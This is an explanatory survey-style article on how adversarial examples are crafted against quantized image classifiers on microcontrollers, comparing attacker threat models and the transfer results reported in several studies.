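# What attackers know: threat models for adversarial examples against quantized embedded neural networks

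## What are adversarial attacks on quantized embedded networks?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the network's input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. An embedded network is one that runs inside a device such as a doorbell camera, a phone or an industrial sensor. Most embedded networks are quantized, meaning engineers train them with 32-bit floating-point numbers, then store and run them with small integers, commonly 8-bit, because small chips have little memory and often lack floating-point hardware. Quantization matters to adversarial attacks because they tend to depend on fine numerical detail, which quantization discards.

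### From training to a microcontroller

The example here is a small image classifier from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for very low-power devices that Banbury, Reddi and colleagues presented in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021). The classifier is a cut-down ResNet, a common design in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer. It takes a 32×32-pixel color picture and returns ten scores, one for each class in the CIFAR-10 dataset, such as airplane, cat or truck. In *David and Goliath* (2024), Costa and Pinto attacked a version they call ResNet-8. It classified 88.3% of test pictures correctly in 32-bit floating point and 87.5% after conversion to 8-bit integers.

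The converted classifier runs on a microcontroller, a single cheap chip that combines a processor and memory. A typical one, the STM32F4, has at most 384 KB of working memory and 2 MB of permanent flash storage, according to *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019). The classifier file takes up 96 KB. With four bytes per weight instead of one, it would be nearly four times as large but would still fit in flash. Working memory is tighter. A single layer output of 32×32 positions and 16 channels takes 16 KB as 8-bit integers and 64 KB as floats, and the chip has to hold several such arrays at once, along with the data for everything else the device does.

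*TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to put a network on the chip. A developer trains the network on an ordinary computer. A converter then removes operations used only in training, folds constants together, quantizes the numbers if asked to, and writes a compact FlatBuffer file. On the device, a runtime (the software that executes the model) reads this file. The application gives the runtime a fixed block of memory, the "arena", because many microcontrollers cannot allocate memory on demand. The application then copies the sensor's data into the input array, and the runtime runs the layers in order and writes ten numbers to the output array.

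TensorFlow Lite Micro is an interpreter that keeps the network as a separate block of data, so a manufacturer can replace the network without rewriting the firmware. The interpreter itself needs less than 2 kB, as Hasanpour, Kirkegaard and Fafoutis note in *EdgeMark* (2025), a review and benchmark of such tools. (Its parent project, TensorFlow Lite, is now called LiteRT.) Other tools, such as STMicroelectronics' STM32Cube.AI, translate the network into C code, which can run faster and use less memory.

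There are three versions of one classifier: the full-precision model from training, the quantized model in the file, and the deployed model, which is the quantized model as a particular runtime and chip execute it. They nearly agree on ordinary pictures. Banbury and colleagues set the benchmark's pass mark at 85%, below the 86.5% their own reference version reached on the 200 test pictures, to leave room for small differences in quantization and optimization.

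### How the numbers become integers

The standard scheme replaces a real number x by an integer q:

q = round(x/s) + z

The scale s is the width of one integer step, and the zero-point z is the integer that stands for exactly 0. If the result falls outside the 8-bit range of −128 to 127, the converter clamps it to the nearest end. An integer q converts back to a real number as s(q − z). *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) set out this scheme, and TensorFlow Lite adopted it.

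Suppose the values in a layer run from −1.0 to 4.1. Dividing that range into 255 steps gives s = 0.02, and z = −78 maps the lowest value to −128.

| Real value x | x/s | Integer q | Value read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 25 | −53 | 0.50 |
| 0.507 | 25.35 | −53 | 0.50 |
| 0.512 | 25.6 | −52 | 0.52 |
| 5.000 | 250 | 127 (clamped from 172) | 4.10 |

Every value between 0.49 and 0.51, an interval called a quantization bucket, maps to −53. A change from 0.495 to 0.507 stays inside the bucket and is lost. A change from 0.509 to 0.511 is six times smaller, but it crosses the edge of the bucket and becomes a full step of 0.02.

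The layers can then work almost entirely in integers. Take a neuron with two inputs, 0.50 and 0.90, which the scale above turns into −53 and −33. Its weights are 0.50 and −0.11, stored with scale 0.01 and zero-point 0 as 50 and −11. The chip subtracts the zero-points, multiplies, and adds the products in a 32-bit integer: 50 × 25 − 11 × 45 = 755. To return to 8 bits, it multiplies this sum by M = s₁s₂/s₃, the input scale times the weight scale, divided by the output scale. If the output uses the same scale and zero-point as the inputs, M is 0.01 and the result is 7.55, which rounds to 8. Adding the zero-point gives −70, which represents 0.16. The exact answer is 0.151. Jacob and colleagues also avoid multiplying by the fractional M. Because the scales are fixed in advance, the chip can multiply by a precomputed integer and then shift the bits.

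Schemes that quantize both weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) do this kind of rounding after every layer. Weight-only schemes round the stored weights but compute in floating point, which saves storage but does less for speed. The difference matters a lot to an attacker because integer activations make the output change in jumps, while the output of a weight-only network still changes smoothly with the input, even though its weights are slightly off.

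Developers can also introduce the rounding either after training or during it. In post-training quantization, they convert the trained network, running sample data through it to find each layer's range. Jacob and colleagues found that this works well enough for large networks but considerably reduces the accuracy of small ones. Their scheme uses a single scale for all the weights in a layer, so one outlying weight stretches the range and leaves every other weight with coarser steps. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the network learns, so that the weights can adapt. With this method, a 50-layer ResNet scored 74.9% on ImageNet in integers, against 76.4% in floating point. Small networks do not always lose much accuracy with post-training quantization, as the tiny ResNet-8 lost only 0.8 points.

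Studies of attacks differ in whether they quantize networks during or after training. Costa and Pinto quantized all their networks after training. Bernhard and colleagues used networks trained with quantization, some with single-bit weights. Results for one kind of network may not hold for the other.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the classifier. It takes an input x, here a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a label. Suppose f(x) is the correct label y. Then x′ is an adversarial example for f if

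f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where x′ is still a valid picture, d is some measure of distance, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

Two distances dominate the literature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both:

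- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

L∞ and L2 distances can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of about 1.7. Switching one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures, so it is a much larger change by L∞ but a smaller one by L2. A perturbation budget is therefore meaningful only if the reader knows which distance it refers to. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither measure matches human perception exactly.

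The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels a pixel can have. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this budget, and *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to microcontroller networks.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that small changes to an input can matter because they add up when there are many of them. Consider one neuron that multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise each pixel with a positive weight by eight levels out of 256 (8/255) and lower each of the others by as much. This moves the neuron's sum by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. Random changes of the same size would typically move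 it by about 0.09, because they mostly cancel.

### Finding the perturbation

In a real network the signs come from the gradient. Training works by computing how the loss J, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, would respond to a small change in each weight. The same computation can hold the weights fixed and ask how J responds to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

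x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attack shifts every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the device maps the 256 brightness levels one to one onto its input integers, a perturbation of exactly 8/255 becomes eight whole steps and survives the input conversion unchanged, so any difficulty for the attacker starts inside the network.

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line across the whole budget, which it isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each:

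xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here "clip" sets any value outside the budget to the nearest limit. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, they used steps of two brightness levels and a budget of eight.

The usual score for such attacks is adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This score depends on the attack used. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. Under attacks with the same budget, its accuracy fell to 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% for twenty steps. A measured adversarial accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it further. Much of the argument about quantized networks is over whether a high figure reflects a robust network or a weak attack.

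FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change to an input and try to increase the network's loss as much as possible within that limit. Another family of attacks looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack based on the two-class linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. The shortest path across a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and a formula gives the exact distance. For a neural network, the attack treats the boundary as flat near the current point, steps to this estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It also lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the point past the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about a fifth the size, in L2, of those FGSM needed to fool the network on 90% of images. Each took 1.1 seconds to compute, compared with 0.18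 seconds for FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner treat the search as an optimization problem. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

where g is positive as long as the network still prefers some other class to the attacker's target, and falls to zero when the target wins. The constant c weighs success against size. The attack tries many values of c to find a small one that still works, with thousands of optimization steps for each. A margin κ in the definition of g lets the attacker ask for more than a bare win, at the price of a larger perturbation.

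Rounding affects small perturbations like these even without quantization, because a stored image has whole-number brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner round their results to valid pixel values and, when rounding spoils an example, repair it by adjusting single pixels. They say earlier work could ignore rounding because its perturbations were much larger. An example that barely crosses the decision boundary may fail when a later step rounds it again.

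Results for one family are given as adversarial accuracy at a budget, and results for the other as an average distance. Adversarial accuracy at ε can be computed from each picture's minimum distance. It is the share of pictures that are correctly classified before the attack and whose smallest successful change exceeds ε. Some studies fit neither form. Costa and Pinto tuned their attacks to try to push the full-precision network below chance, which is 10% for ten classes, and then reused the settings on the quantized versions. Their figures compare precisions under the same attack but don't measure robustness at a common budget.

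### Why rounding gets in the way

All the attacks described so far need a gradient, and rounding doesn't have a useful one. The graph of a rounding function is a staircase. On each flat step the derivative is zero, because a tiny change in the input doesn't change the output. At each jump the derivative is undefined. Huckelberry and colleagues identify these two problems as the barrier to gradient attacks on quantized networks. Computing a gradient involves multiplying the derivatives of successive layers, so a layer of zeros makes the whole product zero. FGSM then has no direction to move in, because sign(0) is 0. Many adversarial examples may still exist, and researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where they do but the model's gradients are useless for finding them.

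Training a network that contains rounding poses the same difficulty, and the standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. It rounds as usual when computing the output but treats rounding as the identity function, with derivative 1, when computing the gradient. In the version that Bernhard and colleagues give for one-bit weights, the derivative is 1 between −1 and 1, and 0 outside that range, where values are clamped.

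If the output is three times the rounded value of x, using the quantizer from the table, then at x = 0.500 the output is 1.50 and the true derivative is 0. The straight-through estimator gives a derivative of 3, so an attacker who wants a larger output increases x. The first two steps of 0.004, to 0.504 and 0.508, don't change the output. The third reaches 0.512, which is in the next bucket, and the output jumps to 1.56. The estimator's gradient was wrong at every point, but it still had the correct sign for increasing the output.

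According to *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), it is highly plausible that the estimator used to train low-precision networks can also carry an attacker's gradient through steps that would otherwise block it. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the estimate can differ from the network's real response, more so with coarse rounding and many layers. Bernhard and colleagues take this as a reason to test quantized networks with gradient-free attacks as well.

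Costa and Pinto go further and rule the method out for the networks in their study. They argue that TensorFlow Lite Micro represents numbers differently between and even within layers, which makes an exact gradient impossible, and that converting everything back to floating point would mean attacking a different model. The file on the device does hold integers and no machinery for computing gradients, but their argument is probably too strong as a claim about what an attacker could ever do. The simulated network that Jacob and colleagues use for training imitates integer inference in floating point, including the rounding, and still passes gradients back. An attacker with the integer weights and their scales and zero-points could presumably build the same kind of simulation for a finished model.

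### Surrogates and threat models

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns and can fully inspect, and then shows them to the target. This relies on the fact that different networks trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. The surrogate may be closely related to the target, as in Costa and Pinto, who use the full-precision version of the network that runs on the device. It may also be a very different network. Huckelberry and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which is much larger than the target, to imitate the answers that the microcontroller's classifier gave to 50,000 pictures. In a direct attack, the attacker makes the examples using the target's own gradients or repeated queries to it.

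The threat model determines which of these an attacker can use. It is a list of assumptions about the adversary's goal, capability and knowledge, and every robustness result depends on it.

Attackers in this literature nearly always try to corrupt the decisions of a trained model. Costa and Pinto exclude attacks on training because, they argue, training mostly takes place in cloud-like environments and not on the device. They also consider only untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. These are easier than targeted attacks, so a network that fails against them might still resist an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer.

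An attacker's capability is what they can access and how much of it they may change, so it includes both the point of entry and the perturbation budget. A physical attacker alters the scene, for instance with a sticker, and the change must still work after passing through a lens and a sensor. A digital attacker writes the pixel values directly. Huckelberry and colleagues motivate their work with stickers on license plates and patterns on clothing, but their attacker bypasses the camera, feeds signals into the chip's sensor interface, and reads the answer from an output pin. This makes experiments much easier to control, but somebody who can replace the camera's signal could send a different picture altogether. They would need to keep the change small only if a person or another system also checks the image.

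Knowledge covers everything the attacker has learned about the target: its architecture, weights, scales and zero-points, the software and chip that run it, and how much of its output they can see. Papers describe full, partial or no knowledge of the model's internals as white-box, gray-box or black-box, but not all define these terms the same way.

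## What can an attacker know about an embedded model?

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of attacks on machine learning, split an attacker's knowledge into four parts:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X is the set of features the model takes as input, f is the learning algorithm, and w is the set of trained parameters. The learning algorithm includes the loss it minimizes and, for a neural network, the architecture. A hat over a symbol marks a substitute. For example, an attacker who knows the architecture and the input format but has to collect similar pictures and train a copy has (D̂, X, f, ŵ).

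Biggio and Roli call an attacker who knows all four parts white-box. Testing against this attacker estimates the worst case, but the estimate is only as good as the attack. Their gray-box attackers usually know X and f but have to find substitutes for D and w, and some have to replace f too. This last group also includes attackers who know the algorithm but find it too hard to optimize against, so they attack a surrogate instead. Research on quantized networks often does this too, so an attack may use much less than the attacker knows. Costa and Pinto, for example, had every integer weight of the networks they tested but computed their gradients on the full-precision versions.

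A black-box attacker has limited knowledge of all four parts, each marked with a hat, but still knows something about the model. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. Adding code that never runs doesn't affect it, so an attacker has to know, or find out, what kind of features the detector uses.

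### The model and its implementation

These four parts leave no obvious place for the number of bits, the runtime or the chip. One could include them in f and w, but an attacker may know a network well and know nothing about how a device runs it. Bernhard and colleagues therefore propose asking twice whether an attacker has white-box or black-box knowledge of an embedded model, first for the abstract model and then for its implementation in the target device.

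They mention only the architecture at the abstract level, so it isn't entirely clear which level the weights belong to. A later review from the same group, *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021), describes one abstract network with several implementations, for instance on a microcontroller, a computer's processor and an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits). It treats quantized weights as a feature of the implementation, and points out that an implementation with altered weights is no longer functionally equivalent to the abstract network. On this division, the floating-point weights belong to the abstract network, while the integer weights, scales and zero-points belong to the implementation.

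An attacker can be less exact about the abstract model than about the implementation. Consider a layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and then a second layer:

y = V · ReLU(Wx + b) + c

Doubling the weights and bias of one first-layer neuron, and halving the weights that carry its output onward, leaves y unchanged. So does reordering the neurons. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, write the general rule as W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb and V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹, where P reorders the neurons and D multiplies each by a positive number. All these versions have the same input gradients, so an attacker who recovers any of them can attack as well as with the original.

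Oesch and colleagues warn that the equivalence may not hold after quantization. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.504 is stored as 0.50. If the weight is first doubled to 1.008, it is stored as 1.01, and half of that is 0.505 rather than 0.50. An attacker who wants to predict exactly what the device will do therefore needs the version that the developer quantized.

The two questions give four combinations, and an attacker is best off knowing both the model and the implementation. Manufacturers who test their own products know both. So does an outsider if the product uses a published network and a public converter, with known settings, on a chip that anyone can buy. Such an attacker can test each adversarial example on a copy of the device before using it.

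Bernhard and colleagues focus on an attacker who knows the model but not its implementation. They consider this realistic because many products use popular architectures such as ResNet. Such an attacker would naturally make adversarial examples on a full-precision model and transfer them to the device. They concede that a more advanced attacker could guess from the hardware's memory and precision limits that the developer must have quantized or pruned the network. This attacker could then quantize a surrogate model without knowing which method the developer used.

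Knowing "the full-precision model" can mean two things. Costa and Pinto quantized their networks after training, so the full-precision model contains the device's weights before rounding. Bernhard and colleagues trained a full-precision network and several quantized ones, which share an architecture and training data but not weights. An attacker with the first kind of full-precision model knows considerably more about the target than one with the second, although both could be described as knowing the model but not its implementation.

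*When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers the reverse case, in which the attacker knows the implementation but not the model. The attacker buys the same type of chip as the target's and knows which software framework the developer used. They run their own network on the purchased chip to learn how to recover the target's logits (the raw class scores) from physical measurements. The paper suggests that such an attacker might come from the team that designed the accelerator. Even this attacker knows only part of the implementation, because the chip and the framework don't reveal the target's scales.

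In the last combination, the attacker knows neither, as with a sealed camera whose maker publishes nothing. It is hard for an attacker to know this little. Joud and colleagues note that a vision task suggests a convolutional network, and a part number printed on the chip may reveal the number format.

### What each piece of implementation knowledge is worth

Real attackers rarely know all or nothing about an implementation, so it helps to take it apart.

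The bit-width gives the number of steps. A layer whose values run from −1.0 to 4.1 has steps of 0.34 at 4 bits, 0.02 at 8 bits and about 0.00008 at 16 bits. An attacker who knows the bit-width but not the range can quantize a surrogate with the same number of steps, but doesn't know where the steps fall. The attacker also needs to know which values are quantized at that bit-width. Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights in some networks and both weights and activations in others, and they always left the input layer and the last layer in full precision.

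The scales and zero-points fix the edges of every quantization bucket, so an attacker who has them can compute whether a given change to a value will be rounded away or become a full step. Without the scales, the integer weights reveal only the proportions between weights that share a scale. To reproduce a layer's output, the attacker also needs the zero-points and the multiplier M that brings the 32-bit sum back to 8 bits. In the neuron worked through earlier, M = 0.01 turned a sum of 755 into an output of −70. An attacker who guessed M = 0.02 would get −63 and pass the error on to the next layer. Knowing one scale doesn't reveal the others, since scales can differ even within a layer.

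Knowing the quantization method may let an attacker derive the integer weights. In post-training quantization, the weight scales are normally calculated from the weights, so an attacker with the full-precision model, the same converter and the same settings should be able to reproduce the integer weights. The activation scales depend on the sample data the developer ran through the network, so the attacker can only approximate these scales by using similar images. Quantization-aware training makes the integer weights harder to derive because the weights keep changing as the network adapts to rounding. An attacker who has only an earlier full-precision version would have to repeat the training and would probably end up with a different network.

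Methods also differ at the same bit-width. DoReFa-Net, which Bernhard and colleagues used for their 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks, rounds a number x between 0 and 1 to n bits as

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1)x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

At two bits, the possible results are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ternary weights also take two bits each if stored simply, but their possible values are −1, 0 and 1, and one variant replaces −1 and 1 with values learned in training. An attacker who knows only that a model has two-bit weights therefore doesn't know what values those weights can take.

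Pruning removes connections to save memory. An attacker who doesn't know about it will rely on connections that no longer exist. For example, an attacker could move the sum of the earlier neuron with 3,072 inputs by about 4.8, but if the developer has pruned half its connections, the same perturbation moves the sum by only about 2.4. Some pruning methods follow a deterministic rule, and an attacker who knows the rule and has the original weights can apply it to find which connections remain.

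The chip limits the model's size and number format. A microcontroller with 2 MB of flash can hold at most about two million 8-bit weights or half a million 32-bit ones, and fewer once the program is stored there too. According to Huckelberry and colleagues, Google's Coral Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU run only quantized networks. The runtime limits the format further by supporting only certain quantization schemes. An attacker who knows the chip and the runtime, and has the model file or a good guess at it, can compute the device's actual output, including how it rounds.

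Preprocessing is any change made to the sensor's data before it reaches the network, such as resizing or cropping. Bernhard and colleagues include it in white-box knowledge. It matters because a gradient attack computes changes to the network's input, while the attacker may control only the data before preprocessing. Suppose a device shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of four pixels. If a perturbation raises two pixels in a block by eight brightness levels and lowers the other two by eight, averaging cancels it. An attacker who knows about the averaging can shift all four pixels in the same direction, so that the average also shifts by eight levels.

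An attacker who knows about a defense can account for it when computing an adversarial example. Bernhard and colleagues, for example, explore a defense that combines several networks with different bit-widths. An attacker who doesn't know this might make an adversarial example for one network and find that the others outvote it, but an attacker who does can search for a perturbation that fools enough of them at once.

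Finally, there is the question of what the output reveals. If the attacker sees the scores for all classes, they can estimate a gradient without any knowledge of the model's internals. The Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) attack, one of those that Bernhard and colleagues used, changes one pixel value i by a small amount h in each direction and compares the results:

∂g/∂xᵢ ≈ (g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

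Here g is a function of the scores that the attacker wants to minimize, and eᵢ picks out the pixel value. The method takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for every value in a 32×32 color picture. It doesn't work with a hard label, because both queries nearly always return the same class. Hard-label attacks usually start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and shrink the difference from the original while keeping the wrong label. Quantization makes scores a little more like hard labels, because small changes can disappear in rounding. If a device stores scores between 0 and 1 as 8-bit integers, changes smaller than about 0.004 may not show up.

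Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, add an intermediate case in which the attacker sees scores for only the few most likely classes. They adapted a strong score-based attack to use just the top score, but it mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label. Extra information may therefore help an attacker little until someone finds a good way to use it.

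### How three papers define their attackers

The three main studies of quantized networks discussed so far give their attackers different combinations of these items.

| Attacker | Architecture and weights | Quantization | Data | Output seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and colleagues, transfer attacker | Architecture known, with a full-precision model to attack | Details unknown, though the attacker may guess | Same dataset as the target's | All class scores, unlimited queries |
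| Costa and Pinto, white-box | Both known | Known, including scales and zero-points | Test set | Full access to the model |
| Costa and Pinto, gray-box | Neither known | Known to be quantized, scales and zero-points secret | Test set | Class probabilities |
| Costa and Pinto, black-box | Neither known | Known to be quantized | Test set | Final decision only |
| Huckelberry and colleagues, black-box | Neither known | Known to use 8-bit integers | Unlabeled samples from the training distribution | Hard label only |

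Costa and Pinto's gray-box and black-box attackers differ mainly in the output they see. Bernhard and colleagues' attacker fits neither definition because it knows the architecture, and it isn't white-box in Costa and Pinto's sense because it doesn't know the scales. So results from the two papers can't be matched by their threat-model labels.

Costa and Pinto define a white-box attacker as having access to every parameter, scale and zero-point of the quantized model, but their white-box attacks only transfer adversarial examples from its full-precision parent. The results therefore don't show what an attacker could do by making full use of the integer weights.

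Huckelberry and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, but this attacker has considerable knowledge and access. The attacker knows that the target uses 8-bit integers, an assumption the researchers justify by pointing to accelerator specifications and hardware limits. The attacker also has physical access to the device for a limited time, can inject digital images, and has data from the distribution on which the developer trained the model. The researchers justify the data assumption by arguing that an attacker could collect images from well-known public datasets. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the 50,000 query images come from the training set, which contains exactly that many. The attacker lacks only the original labels, and can get the device's own labels by querying it.

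Compare this with somebody who has never handled the device, has no similar pictures and gets one chance to show it an altered scene. Both could be called black-box. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks that go by this name and sorted them along four lines:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt
- whether each answer is a hard label, a few top scores or all the scores
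- how far the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data
- whether there is enough of this data to train a useful model

That gives 24 combinations, and they found no published attack for 12 of them. The attacker in Huckelberry and colleagues' work falls under hard labels, complete overlap and plenty of data. Suya and colleagues think attackers in practice are more likely to have a large amount of only somewhat similar data, which hardly any work covers. They also cite evidence that removing the overlap can make attacks much less successful. An attacker who uses a publicly available pretrained model also benefits indirectly from the data used to train it. Huckelberry and colleagues started their surrogates from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of images.

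### Official definitions and a clash with cryptography

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also known as AI 100-2, defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture, hyperparameters and any defenses, so white-box testing covers attacks adapted to those defenses. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, know the parameters but not the training data, or have data distributed like the training data.

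By these definitions, Huckelberry and colleagues describe a gray-box attacker because of the data the attacker has. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, would classify this attacker the same way, since it also counts access to similar training data as gray-box knowledge. Costa and Pinto's gray-box attacker would be black-box under NIST's definitions. NIST treats attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels as two kinds of black-box attack, so seeing class probabilities isn't enough to make an attacker gray-box.

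Even the official terms are ambiguous. Costa and Pinto's white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, but the only data they specify for this attacker is the test data. An attacker without the training data is gray-box under NIST's general definitions, but white-box under its description of white-box evasion attacks, which mentions only architecture and parameters. The definitions also don't mention bit-width, scales, runtime or chip. Full knowledge of the system presumably includes them, but an attacker who knows the full-precision model perfectly and nothing about the implementation falls somewhere in the gray-box range. Bernhard and colleagues' two questions describe that attacker much better.

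Cryptographers use the same color terms differently, which causes confusion because much of the work on embedded devices comes from hardware security. In cryptography, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, while a white-box attacker has unrestricted access to the implementation. A gray-box attacker can also observe side channels, which are physical traces of the computation such as power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. A gray-box attacker in this sense may or may not know the architecture or have similar data.

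The two senses can give the same attacker different labels, as with two attackers described as black-box whom a cryptographer would call gray-box. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes a black-box attacker who doesn't know the architecture, parameters or training data but measures the chip's power use or emissions as it runs. Joud and colleagues also call their attacker black-box, although that attacker can hold a probe to the device or to a clone of it.

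Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by access instead. In their first profile, the attacker can choose inputs and see the normal outputs. In the second, the attacker controls software on the device. The third attacker holds a device and can read its storage, use debugging ports or measure emissions. The fourth has a laboratory and can open the chip. They caution that these profiles don't form a strict hierarchy, since software alone can trigger some hardware faults, and holding a device doesn't automatically give control over its protected parts.

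A threat model has to state the attacker's access and knowledge separately, because an attacker who can only show pictures to a camera may know everything about the published network inside it, and one with the device on a workbench may find its weights encrypted. Oesch and colleagues also want a security claim to state the attacker's budget, such as the number of queries, measurements and captured devices.

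## Do attacks made on a full-precision model work on its quantized version?

They often do. If a developer converts a trained network to 8-bit integers, an attack that uses all of a fixed perturbation budget on the original tends to work almost as well on the converted copy. Attacks that stop at the smallest change that fools the original mostly fail on the copy. Transfer is weaker when the developer trains the quantized network separately, and weakest when its weights and activations have a single bit each. Researchers don't always separate these cases, and *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, notes that some experiments have contradicted each other.

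The attacker in this scenario has the full-precision model but not the deployed one. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) is an early account of how that can happen. A firm compresses a public model to run on a cheap device, and an attacker downloads the same public model. The paper also describes the reverse, in which an attacker buys a security camera, studies the compressed network inside it, and uses the results to attack other products that run the firm's hidden full-precision network.

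One study tested whether adversarial examples transfer from full-precision models to quantized ones and the reverse, using a digit classifier and a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The quantized models had their weights and activations converted to fixed-point numbers and were then fine-tuned. Adversarial examples transferred in both directions. The number of bits the format kept for the whole-number part mattered most. With few of these bits, the format clips large values, which slightly limited the transfer of FGSM-style attacks.

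### Three experiments

Bernhard and colleagues reported much weaker transfer. They trained a full-precision network and separate 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They made adversarial examples on the full-precision network, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) for FGSM and BIM, and tested the other networks on them. BIM is PGD without the random starting point. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with both weights and activations quantized.

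| Attack made on the full-precision network | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 58 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| BIM | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 3 | 64 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
| ZOO | 0 | 77 | 84 | 76 | 83 |

ZOO, which estimates gradients from the network's scores, barely transferred. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Bernhard and colleagues tried several values of the margin κ and reported the quantized networks' results for the best one, which raised the average L2 size of the perturbation from 0.58 to about 0.82. On SVHN, BIM left the 2- to 4-bit networks with 53% to 55% accuracy, compared with 5% for the full-precision network.

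They call this poor transferability, which is fair when compared with the attack's effect on the source network. But BIM still cut the 4-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88% to 26%, a serious loss for anyone relying on that network.

Transfer from binary networks to the full-precision network depended heavily on whether the activations were binary as well as the weights. BIM examples made on a network with 1-bit weights and activations had almost no effect on the full-precision network, which kept 88% accuracy. Examples made on a network with 1-bit weights but full-precision activations reduced its accuracy to 20%.

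Costa and Pinto converted one trained ResNet-8 to lower precisions instead of training a separate network for each, so the weights differ only by rounding. They made adversarial examples on the 32-bit version, rounded them to the quantized network's input format, and tested them on 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Their attacks included AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, two of them versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They also used Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which need only the predicted label. Accuracy is again in percent, on CIFAR-10.

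| Attack made on the 32-bit network | L2 size | Typical change per value, in 8-bit steps | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 0.37 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 0.78 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.19 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
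| GeoDA | 0.77 | 3.54 | 11.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 |

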